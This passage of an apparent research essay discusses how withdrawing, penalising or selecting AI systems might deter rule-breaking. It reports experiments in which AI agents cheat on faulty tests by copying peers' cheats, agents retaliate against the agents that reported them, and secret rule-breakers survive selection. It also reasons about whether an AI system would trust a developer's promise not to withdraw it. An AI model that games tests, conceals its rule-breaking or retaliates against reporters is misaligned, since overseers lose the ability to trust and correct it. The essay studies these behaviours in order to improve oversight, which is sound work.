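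Results on cheating are less encouraging. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. Agents that followed the rules could hand in a correct solution and fail that test, or point out the mistake in it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. Agents could often see a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, and Vaid varied what it contained. These results all come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but from several experiments:

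| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 96% |

Rejecting a cheat is much milder than withdrawing a system. The cheater lost only one submission. In most of the experiments, an automatic check labelled the work. It rejected honest solutions too, because correct code failed the faulty test, so an agent had nothing to gain by complying.

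The audit note comes closer to a withdrawal because it mentions a penalty. It reduced cheating by 28 percentage points, but about two thirds of agents still cheated. The penalty was vague, and the note also mentioned the reversed decision, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from the penalty.

Agents that saw a record of punished cheating still cheated far more often than agents that saw no cheating. One likely reason is that the record contained working code, which showed them how to cheat. An overseer that announces a withdrawal should therefore state which rule the system broke and what happened to it, but leave out details that another system could copy.

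Warnings from honest teammates worked better. When the record had no labels and contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 after one warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two warnings. But in another experiment, 82% still cheated after a warning if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. If an overseer waits weeks to respond to a defection, other systems may already have copied it.

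Some models don't respond to examples of either cheating or honesty. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. In a separate experiment, *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found that two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini nearly always did. The Chinese model DeepSeek cheated 78% of the time with a silent peer, 98% after a message from a cheating peer and 45% after one from an honest peer. If withdrawals work similarly, they would influence only systems that are neither firmly honest nor set on breaking the rule.

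Punishing a system may not change that system's behaviour either. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, agents typically committed another crime within one simulated hour of a sanction, and offenders targeted the agents that had reported them. Rules that blocked harmful actions before they took effect kept crime at zero. But in the study that measured the delay between crimes, one agent, whose prompt encouraged it to create conflict, received 54 of the 57 sanctions. All the agents ran on Grok models, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues had chosen as a worst case.

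A model that responds to penalties in one situation may ignore them in another. When Okamoto and colleagues combined a softly worded rule and weak enforcement with an urgent deadline, compliance was 9% or lower in all 12 models. A system under pressure to finish a task might likewise ignore a past withdrawal, even if it could describe that withdrawal when asked.

### Changing which systems exist

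Withdrawals can remove offenders without deterring anyone, and they can change what developers train next. Both effects are forms of selection, which requires none of the five conditions.

A similar process happens within training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, describes how a trait spreads when a developer trains a model with rewards. For a trait that is visible in the model's answers, the change in how common it is from one training step to the next is

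Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*),

where *s* measures how strongly an answer shows the trait and *ω* is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose a quarter of a model's answers are flattering, and a training step makes each of them 30% more likely. The share of flattering answers rises from 25% to 32.5%. This happens even if the reward never mentions flattery, as long as flattering answers tend to be the ones that score well.

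Soubki and colleagues checked the formula on a small language model that they rewarded only for correct arithmetic. The formula closely tracked changes in how much the model followed users' wrong hints, a trait the reward didn't target.

The same logic applies to a population of systems. Suppose 80 of 100 systems follow the rules, 10 break them openly and 10 break them secretly. The overseer withdraws nine of the open offenders and one of the secret ones. Offenders fall from 20% of systems to 11%, but nine of the ten remaining offenders are secret. If developers build their next models from the surviving systems, open rule-breaking nearly disappears, but secret rule-breaking is as common as before.

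How developers respond to a withdrawal also matters, because changing training to alter one trait can make other traits more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues describe a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely. A developer that responded to a withdrawal by adding many new graded tests for good behaviour might therefore end up with a model that behaves well mainly when it expects to be graded.

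Selection is a good reason to remove misbehaving systems, but not a reason to do so conspicuously or at a large loss. A quiet rollback followed by better training could change the next model just as much as a dramatic withdrawal.

### Making promises credible

An overseer could also offer a system something for complying, but would then have to make a promise believable instead of a threat. In the earlier example of concealment, a developer that kept quiet about a fault had a 30% chance of discovery and would lose 100 from a withdrawal. Suppose an AI system is in the same position, and the developer promises not to withdraw it if it reports the fault. The system should report only if it thinks the developer is more than 70% likely to keep its word. Once the system reports, the developer has the information it wanted and may prefer to break the promise.

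A developer could build a reputation for honesty by keeping its promises to AI systems. Each kept promise would add to its record, as cooperation does between partners, whereas a successful threat would not. But outsiders may never hear about a broken promise, though they notice when a popular model disappears. The system can't sue, and after its withdrawal it can't tell its successors what happened. An independent body could hold the terms of each promise and report publicly on whether the developer kept them.

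Keeping a cheap promise also reveals little about whether a developer would keep an expensive one. Preserving weights takes only storage space, so even a developer with little concern for its promises might do it. Continuing to run an old model on chips that could serve paying customers would be far more expensive. If each tenfold increase in cost cuts the number of developers who would keep a promise to a tenth, a developer that has kept one promise has a one-in-100 chance of keeping another that costs 100 times as much. Some promises would also be unwise to keep, such as a promise to leave a system online even after it has revealed a dangerous flaw. A developer could more safely promise to store the system's weights and try to correct the flaw.

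Developers also routinely mislead their models, often for good reasons. They test models in fictional emergencies, and the documents in Højmark and colleagues' experiment were deliberately false. A model that knows about these practices has reason to suspect that a promise is part of another test. A developer could reserve one public channel for real commitments and never use it in tests or invented training documents. Models that could check this channel would have more reason to believe the developer's promises and threats of withdrawal.
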